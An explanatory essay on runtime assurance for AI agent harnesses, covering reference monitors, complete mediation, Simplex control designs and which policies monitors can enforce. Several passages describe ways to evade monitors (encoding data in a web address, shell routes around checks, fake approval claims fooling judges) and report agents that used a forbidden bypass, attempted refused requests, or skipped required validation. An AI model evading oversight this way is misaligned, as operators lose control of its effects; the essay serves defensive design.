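# What runtime assurance guarantees for AI agent harnesses assume: design-time specification and no bypass

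## What a runtime guarantee for an agent harness claims

An AI agent couples a language model to software that lets it search databases, edit files, send messages, pay bills or take other actions. Runtime assurance means keeping an untrusted component, here the model, within a stated safety rule by checking its actions while it runs and overriding them where necessary. Control engineers apply this idea to aircraft, and by 1972 computer security researchers had worked out a version for machines shared by many users who did not trust one another. Developers of agent software have begun to publish proofs that such a check will hold whatever action the model outputs.

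Each of these proofs assumes that somebody wrote the right rule and described the system accurately before the agent started, and that every action the rule covers passes through the check while the agent runs. The proof's value for a particular deployment depends on whether these assumptions are true there, which the proof alone usually cannot show.

### One tool call, from proposal to effect

An agent harness is the software around the model. In *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a 2026 report from the United Nations University Institute in Macau, Liu defines it as the runtime infrastructure that mediates between model output and external action, keeps state between model calls, constrains the choice of actions, and holds memory and recovery outside the model. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a pair consisting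 of a model and a harness. The model proposes actions and the harness carries them out.

Suppose a shop runs an agent that answers customers and can issue refunds. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The harness assembles a prompt from the shop's instructions, the conversation so far and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns text that includes, in a fixed format, the name of a refund tool, an order number and an amount of £40. No money has moved yet. The harness parses the text, recognises a tool call and checks it against the shop's permission rules. If the rules allow the refund, the harness calls the payment service, using a credential that the model doesn't need to see, and the payment service sends £40 to the customer's bank. That transfer is the effect, a change outside the agent that deleting the conversation would not undo. The payment service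 returns a confirmation, which the harness appends to the conversation as an observation for the next call to the model.

The payment service and the order database are part of what Liu calls the environment, the task world in which the agent acts. The harness sits between the environment and the model, so it is the obvious place for a check.

"Harness" also has an older meaning in software, a rig for running tests or benchmarks on a program from outside. To distinguish agent harnesses from these, *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) sets four conditions: an agent harness runs a loop of reasoning, action and observation; gives the model tools; manages what enters and leaves the model's context; and has at least one control that works even if the model doesn't follow instructions. Code that rejects refunds above £100 meets the last condition, but a prompt that forbids them does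 not, because the model may ignore it. A cap on the number of steps would also meet it, so a system can qualify as a harness and still guarantee almost nothing about its effects.

### Checking actions, as against training, filtering and logging

In runtime assurance, a trusted component called the monitor allows, refuses or changes each proposed action according to a written policy. When refusal alone would be dangerous, as with an aircraft in flight, the monitor also needs a safe fallback controller to switch to.

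Training acts earlier than a runtime monitor, by changing what the model proposes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers reward the answers that human raters prefer; in Constitutional AI, they train the model to criticise and revise its own answers against written principles. McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, argues that such methods make some outputs less likely but don't make any impossible. Over a million calls, a model that proposes a forbidden refund once in 10,000 calls will propose about a hundred of them, which a working monitor will block.

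A text filter looks for harmful or private content in what the model writes. The trouble with relying on it for effects is that a tool call for £40 reads the same whether or not the shop has already refunded the lamp. Logging has a different limit, since a log entry can reveal a double refund but cannot stop it. Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness Engineering*, accordingly keep the two jobs apart in their list of eleven harness responsibilities. A missing permission boundary leads to unsafe actions, while a missing observability layer leads to failures that nobody can diagnose. (McCann uses "monitoring" for observation without the power to block, so his criticism of monitoring does not touch a monitor that can refuse.)

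McCann draws another advantage of monitors from Rice's theorem of 1953, which shows that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A tool that tried to certify in advance everything an agent's code might do would run into that result. A monitor only has to check one proposed action, received as structured data, such as whether a refund has a valid order number and an amount within the limit. It avoids the problem only when the proposed action is that transparent. If the action is "run this script", the monitor would again have to determine what a program will do.

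### The form of the guarantee

Write D for the design-time assumptions (the policy and the description of the system are correct), M for complete mediation (every action that the policy covers reaches the monitor before it takes effect) and W for the assumption that the monitor works as specified. Let s₀ be the starting state and P the policy, understood as a condition on states. The guarantee is then:

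(D ∧ M ∧ W) ⇒ every state s reachable from s₀ satisfies P

The usual proof is an induction over steps. In the shop example, the policy is that refunds may not exceed £500 a day, and the state is the day's running total. The total starts at zero, which satisfies the policy. If the total is t and the model proposes a refund of r, the monitor allows it only when t + r is at most £500, so the new total also satisfies the policy. A refused refund leaves the total unchanged. Since nothing else can change the total, it never exceeds £500, however many refunds the model proposes or why. The main attraction of the proof is that it needs no facts about the model, but it does depend on its other premises, especially that nothing else can change the total.

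Now suppose that the payment password is also in a file that the agent can read, and that the agent can run scripts. A script could then pay out money without calling the monitor. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to this shop because it only covers systems without such a route. Refunds may still stay below £500 every day for years, because the model never tries the script or because the bank has its own limit, but the proof gives no evidence that they will.

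A clean record does not repair the premise either. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, made a similar point about "tiger teams", groups that test a system by trying to break into it. When a team succeeds, the owner learns of a flaw. When it fails, Anderson held, all anyone can state is that the security of the system is unknown. (He added that no known team had yet failed.)

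If the proof is valid but the shop pays out £540 in a day, at least one premise must have been false. An investigator can then check each premise to find out which.

### The reference monitor

Anderson wrote his study for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some of these users would write and run their own programs, and he assumed that one of them might be malicious. A tool-using agent poses much the same problem, because the untrusted party is already inside the system and may be able to run arbitrary code.

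His answer was the reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to other programs, data or devices against a list of what the user may do. He pictured the list as a matrix with users and programs in the rows, files and devices in the columns, and privileges such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Agent policies often need more than a matrix can hold. A cell can record that an agent may issue refunds, but not that it may issue only up to £500 a day, because that limit depends on the amount of each refund and on what the agent has already refunded that day.

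Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism, and each also applies to agent harnesses. First, it must be tamper-proof, since a check is worthless if the untrusted program can alter it, as a coding agent can when it is able to edit its own permission file. Second, it must always be invoked. If the check is off for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and open to full analysis. Anderson explicitly applied this to the operating system in the study's second volume. Third, the mechanism must be small enough to analyze and test completely, which Anderson equated in the second volume with being capable of proof.

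Meeting one requirement can make another harder to meet, as Anderson's example shows. On the Honeywell 635 computer, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. For input and output, however, the program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, most of which ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. GCOS III could itself be counted as the checking mechanism, but with its supporting software it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it. Anyone who certifies an agent harness must likewise either route each component with direct access to effects through the monitor, or count that component as part of the monitor and verify it.

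The second requirement is still called complete mediation, the name Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave it in their 1975 list of design principles for protecting information. The course page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* quotes them: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." For agents, the objects are tools, files, credentials and network connections, and recent proofs such as the one for the harness PocketFlow state this rule as a formal condition.

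McCann gives an example of how mediation can fail without anyone switching off a check. An agent can send email, query a database and browse the web, and a filter inspects outgoing email for sensitive information. The agent queries the database for sensitive data, encodes the result in a web address and passes the address to the browser, which sends it out. The filter works correctly but never inspects the data, because the data doesn't leave by email.

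Near-complete mediation gives a much weaker guarantee than it seems to. If a check covers 99% of the routes to an effect and each action independently has a 1% chance of taking an uncovered one, McCann calculates a 63% chance of at least one unchecked action in a hundred, and 99.996% in a thousand. The calculation is a fair warning, but its independence assumption is crude. An agent that uses the same four tools all day may never take an uncovered route, while an attacker who knows of one will steer the agent to it. An unchecked action also need not be harmful.

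Writers disagree about how to achieve complete mediation. McCann, who writes from the company Mashin, holds that developers cannot add it to an existing agent as a layer. In McCann's view, the architecture must separate computation from effects, so that code can only request an effect and a single boundary performs it. Anderson also saw little chance of securing a system by retrofit. These views seem too strict for agents. An operator can put an existing agent in a container with no credentials and no network except a connection to the monitor, which blocks other routes without changing the agent. The guarantee then depends on the container, which is close to McCann's own objection that sandboxes leave an implementation users must trust.

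### Four kinds of assumption

The premises D, M and W divide into four assumptions, which fail in different ways and call for different evidence.

The policy must be right. Suppose an office's payment software requires a manager's signature for any invoice above £1,000, and an employee buys £3,000 of equipment on four invoices of £750. The software applies its rule correctly each time, so the purchase needs no signature. McCann concedes that under his own approach, a system with a bad policy will faithfully carry it out. No proof about enforcement can help, because the proof takes the policy as given. Enforcing the shop's £500 limit, for instance, doesn't stop a refund to the wrong customer.

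The formal description of the system used in the proof, called the model, must correspond to the system itself. Suppose a booking program never lets two meetings overlap in the same room, but stores one office's times in London time and another's in Paris time. It accepts bookings for 14:00 London time and 15:00 Paris time, which are the same moment, so two groups arrive at once although the program's records show no overlap. The refund agent has a similar weakness. If the payment service times out after sending the money, and the harness records the refund as failed, the running total no longer matches the money paid. Anderson therefore asked for a proof that the modelled system is secure and a demonstration that the implementation corresponds to the model, both before certification. The demonstration is usually harder to produce, because it concerns a running system and all its surroundings.

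The guarantee assumes complete mediation, meaning that every action the agent takes passes through the runtime check. An accounting program may refuse changes to a month the firm has closed, but a bookkeeper with the database password can still change an entry by opening the table in another program. This assumption is also the one most likely to become false later. McCann points out that an agent's range of possible actions grows with every tool its developers add, and a tool added in a hurry may connect directly to the payment service without going through the check.

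The guarantee holds only if the trusted base works. The trusted base is everything the guarantee depends on that the proof does not check. For example, suppose a backup program uses checksums to compare each copy with the original, but a fault in the checksum library makes it report a match for every file above a certain size. The program will miss corrupt copies of large files even though its own logic is correct. Anderson counted on properly working hardware, reliable identification of users, physical protection of the machine and secure communications. He also wanted compilers certified free of hidden "trap doors", or else independent checks on their output. For an agent harness, the trusted base will normally include the operating system, the store that holds the monitor's records, the service that keeps its credentials, and any of the monitor's own code that the proof leaves out.

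## The Simplex architecture in control systems

Simplex is a design that lets a machine capable of doing damage run a controller that nobody has proved safe. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presented it as a way to install new control software while a plant keeps running, and demonstrated it on semiconductor manufacturing equipment. Engineers have since applied it to neural networks that steer robots and aircraft. The assumptions behind a runtime guarantee are easy to see in Simplex because physics provides most of the system's description, and when an assumption is wrong, the resulting error can be measured in metres.

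### Three parts and a switching rule

A Simplex system has an advanced controller, a fallback controller and a decision module. The advanced controller performs well, but nobody has verified it. The fallback is simpler and usually more cautious, and engineers have proved that it keeps the machine safe if it takes over within a known range of states. The decision module, which is the monitor, reads the sensors at regular intervals and chooses which controller drives the machine until the next check.

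Checking that the next state is safe would not be enough. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that physical systems have inertia, so by the time the next state looks bad it may be too late to correct. For example, a car one metre from a wall at 20 m/s hasn't hit anything yet, but no command can prevent the crash.

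The module therefore works with recoverable states. A state is recoverable if the fallback, taking over there, would keep the machine safe indefinitely under every disturbance the designers allowed for. With R for the set of recoverable states and T for the time between checks, the rule is:

keep the advanced controller at state x only if every state it could reach from x within time T is safe and in R

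The proof is an induction like the one for the shop's refunds. The machine starts in R. If the module keeps the advanced controller, the machine is still in R at the next check, and if the module switches, the fallback takes over from a state it can handle. The proof depends only on what the machine can physically do in T seconds, so it holds however the advanced controller picks its commands.

R belongs to one particular fallback. If the fallback can only brake, the module will take over from an advanced controller that was about to swerve neatly round the obstacle. (R can be no larger than what control theorists call the viability kernel, the states from which at least one controller could stay safe.)

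### A braking example

A vehicle travels at v = 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and the module checks every T = 0.5 s. The advanced controller can accelerate at up to a = 2 m/s². The fallback brakes at b = 5 m/s² until the vehicle stops.

In the worst case the advanced controller accelerates as hard as it can until the next check. The vehicle then covers

vT + ½aT² = 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 m

and reaches 21 m/s. Braking from that speed takes

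(v + aT)² / 2b = 441 / 10 = 44.1 m

So the module may leave the advanced controller in charge only if the gap is at least 54.35 m; otherwise it must switch at once. Braking immediately from 20 m/s would take 40 m. The other 14.35 m are needed to let the untrusted controller drive for another half-second.

If the real brakes manage only 4 m/s², stopping from 21 m/s takes 55.1 m instead of 44.1 m. A vehicle that passed its last check with exactly 54.35 m to spare then needs about 11 m more than it has, and hits the obstacle at roughly 34 km/h. Every check ran on time and the module switched exactly when its rule required, but the design falsely assumed that the real brakes matched the modelled ones. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, makes the general point that Simplex copes well with software failures, but a physical failure can change the system's dynamics so that the original design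 no longer works.

A designer can assume the weaker brakes from the start, which raises the threshold to 65.4 m. On a vehicle with good brakes, the fallback then takes control 11 m earlier than it needs to. In dense traffic, the advanced controller might hardly ever drive.

### What the designers fix in advance

The braking rule contains five kinds of design-time decision, and each can be wrong while the module works perfectly.

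| Fixed in advance | In the example | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Acceleration up to 2 m/s², braking at 5 m/s² | Worn brakes manage 4 m/s² |
| Disturbance bounds | A level road | On a 5% downhill slope, gravity takes about 0.5 m/s² off the braking and adds nearly 5 m to the stop |
| Safe set | The vehicle stays short of a stationary obstacle | The obstacle is a lorry reversing towards the vehicle |
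| Fallback | Brake to a standstill and stay there | The vehicle comes to rest on a level crossing |
| Timing | A check every 0.5 s and brakes that act at once | After one missed check, the advanced controller may accelerate for a full second, and the stop then needs 69.4 m |

Finding R is much harder for most machines. If the dynamics and the safety limits are linear, engineers can compute a fallback and a decision module by a standard method, but Mehmood and colleagues note that no direct method exists for nonlinear systems. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) had to design a separate switching rule for each of their two machines. For a pendulum balanced upright on a rotating arm, they estimated the region from which the safe controller could restore balance. For a wheeled rover with a camera and a laser scanner, equations covering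 every hazard were too hard to write, so they set limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles. Such limits are easier to write down, but there is less proof that the fallback can recover from every state within them.

In a control system, complete mediation means that the actuators accept commands only from the decision module. If a maintenance port can also open the throttle, the figure of 54.35 m no longer applies. Nesti and colleagues enforce this condition with a hypervisor, a thin layer of software that divides one chip between isolated operating systems. The neural controller runs under Linux in a part they treat as untrustworthy. Sensing, actuation, the safe controller and the monitor run in the other part, and when the monitor switches to the safe controller, it disconnects the neural controller's output. The sensors need the same protection as the actuators, because a controller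 that could falsify the speed reading could make the vehicle unsafe without access to the brakes. The designers decide at configuration time which part can use which device, so the trusted base also includes the hypervisor and that configuration.

### Black-Box Simplex

The traditional design needs a proof that the fallback is safe from every state the advanced controller might reach. Such proofs are hard to produce for many of the best control methods, including neural networks. Black-Box Simplex, by Mehmood and colleagues, removes this requirement. Its module checks a concrete plan at every step, so neither controller needs to be verified.

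The advanced controller proposes one command, and the fallback builds a sequence of commands that begins with it. For the vehicle, the sequence might be "accelerate for half a second, brake to a standstill, stay there". The module tests the sequence by simulation or, where disturbances matter, by computing every state the system could reach. If the sequence passes, the module stores it and carries out its first command. If the sequence fails or the test takes too long, the module continues with the sequence it stored earlier.

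A command sequence passes only if it is permanently safe, meaning that the system stays within its limits at every later step, under every disturbance in the model, while it runs through the commands and then repeats the last one forever. A command is recoverable if, whatever the disturbance, it leads to a state from which some permanently safe sequence exists.

Mehmood and colleagues prove two theorems. Under the safety theorem, the system stays within its limits whatever either controller outputs, provided that it starts with a permanently safe command sequence stored and the module accepts only permanently safe sequences. This holds because the module only replaces one safe sequence with another, and the rest of a safe sequence is still safe after its first command runs.

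A module that rejects every proposal also satisfies this theorem, so the transparency theorem gives conditions under which the advanced controller keeps control at every step. The advanced controller's commands must always be recoverable, the fallback must find a permanently safe continuation whenever one exists, and the module must accept every permanently safe sequence. Few real systems will meet all three conditions exactly, but they indicate where to look when a monitor interferes too often.

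Someone still has to supply the first safe sequence. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues expect this to be much easier than building a fallback that works from anywhere. A parked car only has to keep its brake on. The task is harder for machines that cannot stop. A swarm of fixed-wing aircraft could fly in non-intersecting circles until a human intervenes. In one case study, a group of robots crossed a circle, and the module checked that their straight-line paths from the end of each plan would never meet. In another, neural networks with direct control steered groups of F-16s into collisions. With the module in place, fifteen aircraft crossed a circle and stayed 1,500 feet apart.

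This design would also fail with worn brakes, because the module would simulate the stop at 5 m/s². Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes an accurate model, but don't consider this too burdensome because offline control theory makes the same assumption. That seems fair for an aircraft, whose behaviour engineers can measure and model. The design requires trust in the module and its model instead of the fallback.

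Neural Simplex, a variant for learned controllers, adds a way to retrain the neural network after it proposes an unsafe action and a way to return control to it.

### What NASA proved once, and what each system must prove

Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, wrote the Simplex architecture as a formal program and proved a general rule about it in PVS, a proof assistant. In the program, S is the safety property, M is the condition that the module checks, τ is the longest time between checks, and G is a condition that must hold when the fallback takes over. At each check, the program runs the advanced controller until the next check, at most τ later, if M holds; otherwise it runs the fallback.

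The general rule establishes that S always holds, provided the engineers of a particular system prove three things about it:

1. At the start, S holds, and so does M or G.
2. From any safe state, a monitored run of the advanced controller ends in a safe state, and if M has failed by then, G holds.
3. From any state where G holds, the fallback preserves S however long it runs.

The rule saves engineers from proving the switching logic again for each machine, but these three obligations still contain all the physics. In the paper's example, a vehicle starts at rest and must stay a distance D from a wall at position W. The advanced controller is a black box whose acceleration never exceeds A, and the fallback decelerates at A. While working out the proof, Slagel and colleagues found that the monitor must check the vehicle at least every √((W − D)/A) seconds. If W − D is 100 m and A is 4 m/s²,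 that is 5 s. A vehicle accelerating at A for 5 s covers 50 m and reaches 20 m/s, so it needs the other 50 m to stop.

The same example shows that a proof guarantees only the property as stated. The paper's fallback does not stop decelerating at zero speed, so the modelled vehicle can then drive backwards. The proof still holds because S concerns only the wall ahead.

The formal program also has exactly two branches, one for each controller, so no command in the model can reach the wheels any other way. Complete mediation is therefore built into the model, but whether it holds in the real vehicle has to be checked by inspection. Slagel and colleagues set aside the many difficulties of deploying such a system in industry, and they leave it to each system's designers to define the switch back to the advanced controller.

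### From vehicles to software agents

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) compares the language model to a controller and the software around it to the plant, the control engineer's term for the thing under control. One part of Simplex carries over well to agents. A proof that does not depend on the advanced controller's internals still holds when developers replace the model, which they do every few months. The basic idea is also not limited to vehicles and aircraft. Crenshaw (2008) described Simplex as a general technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

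The first problem is modeling the dynamics. Engineers can write an equation for how a car responds to its brakes, but they have no agreed equation for how a supplier responds to an email or how a company's systems respond to a changed configuration file. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) states that a filter blocks only the violations its model can predict, and *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that nobody can list an agent's possible failures at design time.

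In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) built and tested a set of checks that all had to pass before a coding agent could write a file. A model from another company wrote 124 new test cases blind. The checks missed 35 of the 79 faults in these cases because no detector existed for them, so stricter rules for combining the checks would not have helped. Because the cases were synthetic, the proportion means little for real deployments.

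This objection is weaker against narrow policies. The shop's daily refund total has well-defined dynamics, since the new total is the old one plus the refund. But nobody can write down the dynamics for a policy as broad as "Do nothing that harms the customer."

Software agents also have many effects that cannot be undone. In the braking example, the fallback can act after the advanced controller has made a mistake, because the car still has room to stop after half a second of bad driving. But once an agent has emailed a customer list to a stranger, no command can retrieve it. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) lists irreversible external effects as one of four features of agents that strain the usual theory of runtime enforcement.

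A monitor can sometimes make recovery possible when it otherwise would not be. *FIRE* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) describes an agent that opened the only copy of a damaged database before copying its log, and so altered the evidence it was supposed to recover. The paper's remedy is to deny any command that would open or repair the database until a complete copy exists, so that a botched repair is recoverable.

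The routes to an effect are also harder to list for an agent than for a vehicle. Designers can wire a vehicle's throttle, brakes and steering to one module, but an agent with a shell can write a new program that reaches the network in a way nobody listed. Zabolotnii recounts a reported case in which an agent found an interface that bypassed the rules of its task environment, used it despite an explicit instruction not to, and saved the method as a reusable skill.

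Researchers who borrowed the design in 2026 have mostly been careful about this. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, tested seven language models and found that several refused a malicious request in words and then attempted it. They proposed a supervision layer modelled on Simplex, but called the transfer non-trivial and left formal guarantees to future work. In a replay of the recorded failures, the layer flagged every unsafe call before the call changed anything. This is weak evidence because the layer reused logic from the scorer that had helped classify the runs.

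*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging language models' advice to industrial plants, adopts the separation between proposer and checker but states that it "does not inherit the formal safety guarantees". Zabolotnii likewise calls his scheme a policy-level schema, not an implemented safety guarantee. Even for physical machines that contain language models, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) keeps Simplex as the runtime layer but doesn't let the language model control the machine directly. The paper also lists specification and the fidelity of the system model as open problems.

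### When refusing is a safe fallback

Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, observe that systems built on foundation models typically lack a verified fallback and a formal condition for switching to it. One could reply that software agents seldom need an elaborate fallback, because a monitor can usually refuse a tool call and leave the world unchanged, whereas a car at speed must take some action.

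The reply is right for many policies. In Black-Box Simplex's terms, refusal works if "do nothing, for ever" is a permanently safe sequence from the current state. This is true for the shop's daily refund limit and for any other rule that only prohibits actions, such as a ban on sending customer data outside the company.

Halting the agent fails as a safe fallback when the agent is partway through a task. For example, an agent may open a firewall port so that a supplier can upload a file, intending to close it afterwards. If the monitor halts the agent before it does so, the port stays open. Halting also fails when conditions keep changing without the agent. Misra and colleagues treat "hold", "verify" and "escalate" as proper responses when evidence is poor, but they also let each plant's profile define when delay becomes unsafe, because a chemical reactor that is losing its cooling keeps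 heating up during the delay.

Stopping can also undo an agent's work. Agarwal and Jain saw agents write a working server, confirm that it answered and end their turn. The server then shut down along with the agent's session. They also warn that repeated denials can deadlock a task. A deadlocked agent may be safe, but its owner will be tempted to switch the monitor off.

Zabolotnii allows a system to escalate a decision to a qualified human reviewer only while that person can answer before the deadline. Otherwise, the system must defer or stop rather than approve by default. This rule is sensible, but it assumes the system has a safe state to wait in.

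For the firewall port, an operator could borrow Black-Box Simplex's idea of having a recovery plan ready before the risk begins, as it is for the vehicle. Before letting the agent open the port, the monitor could require a stored command that closes it and a timer outside the agent that will run the command. This requires assuming at design time that the credential for closing the port will still be valid when the timer fires and that nothing harmful will come through before then. No stored command can undo the email to a stranger, so the monitor has to judge it correctly before the agent sends it.

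## Which policies can be written in advance and enforced at run time

A monitor can easily enforce the shop's £500 refund limit, because it only has to add the next refund to the total so far and check the result. The rule "every customer who complains eventually gets a reply" is hard to enforce this way, because the reply could still come, so the agent has never definitely broken the rule. Computer scientists worked out the theory behind this difference for ordinary programs in the 2000s, and *What Can Be Enforced?* adapts it to agents that use tools.

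### Safety properties and edit automata

In 2000 Fred Schneider showed that a monitor which can only watch a program and stop it enforces safety properties and nothing beyond them. The theory treats a run as a trace, meaning its actions in order, and a policy as the set P of permitted traces. P is a safety property if every forbidden trace x has a finite beginning that no continuation can put right:

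x ∉ P ⇒ for some n, no trace that begins x₁ … xₙ is in P

A bad prefix is the beginning of a run that already violates the policy, whatever happens next. If the policy caps daily refunds below £540, a refund that takes the day's total to £540 completes a bad prefix. A run that is still waiting for a required reply is not a bad prefix, because the reply could still come.

A deadline turns the rule about replies into a safety property, because nothing can repair the breach once 24 hours have passed in silence. A monitor still can't enforce it by refusing actions, since it cannot refuse the passing of time. (Basin and colleagues separated events that a monitor can control from those it can only observe in 2013.)

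Ligatti, Bauer and Walker gave the monitor more power in 2005. Their edit automata can hold back an action and insert it later, so they can enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", which isn't a safety property. The automaton keeps each payment in a buffer and releases it only when the confirmation arrives.

*What Can Be Enforced?* proves that a monitor loses this power if it must decide on each action immediately and cannot undo it. If it lets the payment through, the confirmation may never come, and if it refuses, it may block a run in which the confirmation was the next step. A harness that stages effects before releasing them can recover some of this power if the agent can continue without the result.

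By the paper's first theorem, a monitor can enforce a policy that permits at least one trace exactly when the policy is a safety property and the monitor's memory and tests are sufficient to recognise the policy's bad prefixes. To enforce a policy, the monitor must be sound, meaning that no bad prefix takes effect whatever the agent proposes, and transparent, meaning that it changes none of the agent's proposals if they all comply.

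If the policy is a safety property, a monitor can enforce it by tracking the run and refusing any action that would complete a bad prefix. Conversely, suppose the policy isn't a safety property. Then there is a forbidden trace whose every finite prefix can be extended to a permitted one. A transparent monitor must allow each step of that trace, so it allows the whole trace and isn't sound.

Letting the monitor rewrite an action doesn't enlarge the class of enforceable policies, although a harmless substitute may inconvenience the user less than a refusal. Referring the action to a person doesn't enlarge the class either, but this assumes the person never approves a violation.

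### Three policies for an assistant that sends email and moves money

| Policy | What the monitor observes | What it remembers | What it judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| No email with personal data to anyone off the approved list | The recipient and the whole text | The approved list | Whether the text contains personal data |
| No more than a fixed sum to any one recipient in a day | The recipient, the amount and the date from a trusted clock | A total for each recipient and day | Nothing beyond arithmetic |
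| No sending after the user revokes access | Each revocation and each attempt to send | One yes-or-no flag | Nothing, if the revocation is an explicit command |

The daily cap works like the shop's refund limit, except that each recipient has a separate total. With a cap of £500, a supplier who received £300 in the morning can't receive another £250 in the afternoon, but a different supplier can. The monitor starts a new total for each recipient every day, so it never has to reset one. The weakness is that a supplier with two account numbers counts as two recipients and can receive £1,000 a day, unless somebody has linked the accounts beforehand.

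The revocation rule needs the least memory, but it works only if the revocation reaches the monitor. A button in the settings can set the flag directly. If the user types "please stop writing to my clients" in the chat, something has to interpret the message before the flag can be set.

The first policy is also a safety property, but the theorem covers it only if the monitor has an error-free way to identify personal data, which nobody has. A search for phone numbers and addresses would let through "Ask Mrs Lee's husband how the chemotherapy went", which discloses medical information.

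### Where agents strain the theory

Besides irreversible effects, *What Can Be Enforced?* identifies three features of agents that the classical theory did not have to handle together. Actions carry unbounded data, the judgments a policy relies on can be wrong, and untrusted text can steer what the agent proposes. The paper gives separate theorems for these and does not claim a single theorem that covers them all.

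Unbounded data matter most when someone wants to check a policy before using it. One obvious check is whether a rule can ever fire, since a typo might leave a rule that never blocks anything. No algorithm can answer this for every rule if rules may use two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero. Such rules can simulate any computer program, so deciding whether a rule can fire would mean deciding whether an arbitrary program halts. A monitor can still enforce any one of these rules step by step, but the people who write the rule may be unable to tell in advance whether it will ever block anything.

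The daily cap avoids the problem because its totals only rise. Once a total has passed £500, its exact value no longer matters, so the checker has finitely many cases to handle. It also needs to check only one recipient, because recipients don't affect one another's totals. The paper proves that a family of such rules, including caps, quotas and revocation, can be checked using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the rule.

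Suppose a monitor relies on a fallible judge, such as a language model that scores each action for risk, and blocks actions that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more legitimate actions. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, each miss rate has a minimum achievable rate of false blocks, given the information available to the judge. Combining several judges that have the same information cannot lower that minimum.

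An operator can still obtain a guarantee by calibrating the threshold on known violations. To keep the chance of an unsafe run below δ over H actions, the operator limits the chance of missing any one violation to δ/H. For a 5% limit over 20 actions, that is 0.25% per action. The operator then needs at least 399 known violations to set any threshold other than one that blocks everything. The guarantee also assumes that violations at run time resemble those in the calibration set.

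An attacker breaks that assumption. If planted text can raise the miss rate by η per action, the bound on unsafe runs rises from δ to δ + Hη. With η at two percentage points, the 5% limit in the example becomes 45%. In the paper's experiment, which held the threshold fixed, adding a 16-token claim of administrator approval to the judge's input raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of eleven judges.

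### The price in usefulness

The paper tested 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted text is meant to hijack an agent. At a 5% miss target, every judge's calibrated threshold blocked all instructions, mostly because there was too little data. That target requires 19 known violations, and each half of the data had about 17. At a 10% target, a judge built on the Gemma-2-9B model missed about 1% of violations and blocked 78% of legitimate instructions.

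Those figures probably overstate the share of legitimate calls a well-informed judge would block, because the judges saw bare instructions without the history of the run. On 60 complete tool calls, a judge with seven billion parameters met the 10% target while blocking only 3% of legitimate calls. Knowing where an instruction came from can also help. In another test, models rated identical calls twice, once with the instruction coming from the user and once from a tool's output. The same seven-billion-parameter model rated the unauthorised version as riskier in 116 of 123 pairs, while a three-billion-parameter model did so in only 15.

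In live tests with a small agent, a strict monitor cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but it blocked 78% of calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A lenient monitor blocked 12% of calls and barely affected task completion, but it only cut successful attacks to 30, which wasn't a statistically significant reduction. The tradeoff between security and task completion may be better with more capable models.

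Operators can't use recordings made without the monitor to work out how much it will have to block. The paper constructs two systems that behave identically until the monitor blocks something. One then stops safely, while the other may propose a new violation that the monitor must also block. Only a test with the monitor switched on can distinguish them.

### From written rules to formal ones

Before any of these theorems applies, someone has to turn an organisation's wishes into a precise rule. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes sensible but untested criteria for deciding which rules to enforce at run time. Under these criteria, a rule belongs at run time if the relevant facts are visible before the action, the rule is clear-cut, and review afterwards would be too late. In Koch's example of an agent that buys supplies for a company, "Purchases above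 €5,000 require human approval" meets the criteria. Koch leaves "Supplier ranking should remain fair, explainable, and contestable", which does not meet them, to the design of the ranking, audits and human review.

Even precise rules can be mistranslated into a formal language. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) call specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the right meaning. One benchmark is weak evidence, and a short permission rule may be easier to translate than a whole planning problem. But a mistranslated rule can still have valid syntax, so a syntax check won't reveal the mistake.

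In *VIGIL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to automate the translation for skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that an agent can load. Skills usually come with written rules, but nothing makes the agent follow them. In one recorded run, an agent processing dashcam video for a self-driving car estimated the camera's motion and used the estimate to mark moving objects. The rules required it to validate the estimate first, but it only checked the format of the final file. Each call looked harmless by itself, so a monitor that examined one call at a time would have missed the violation.

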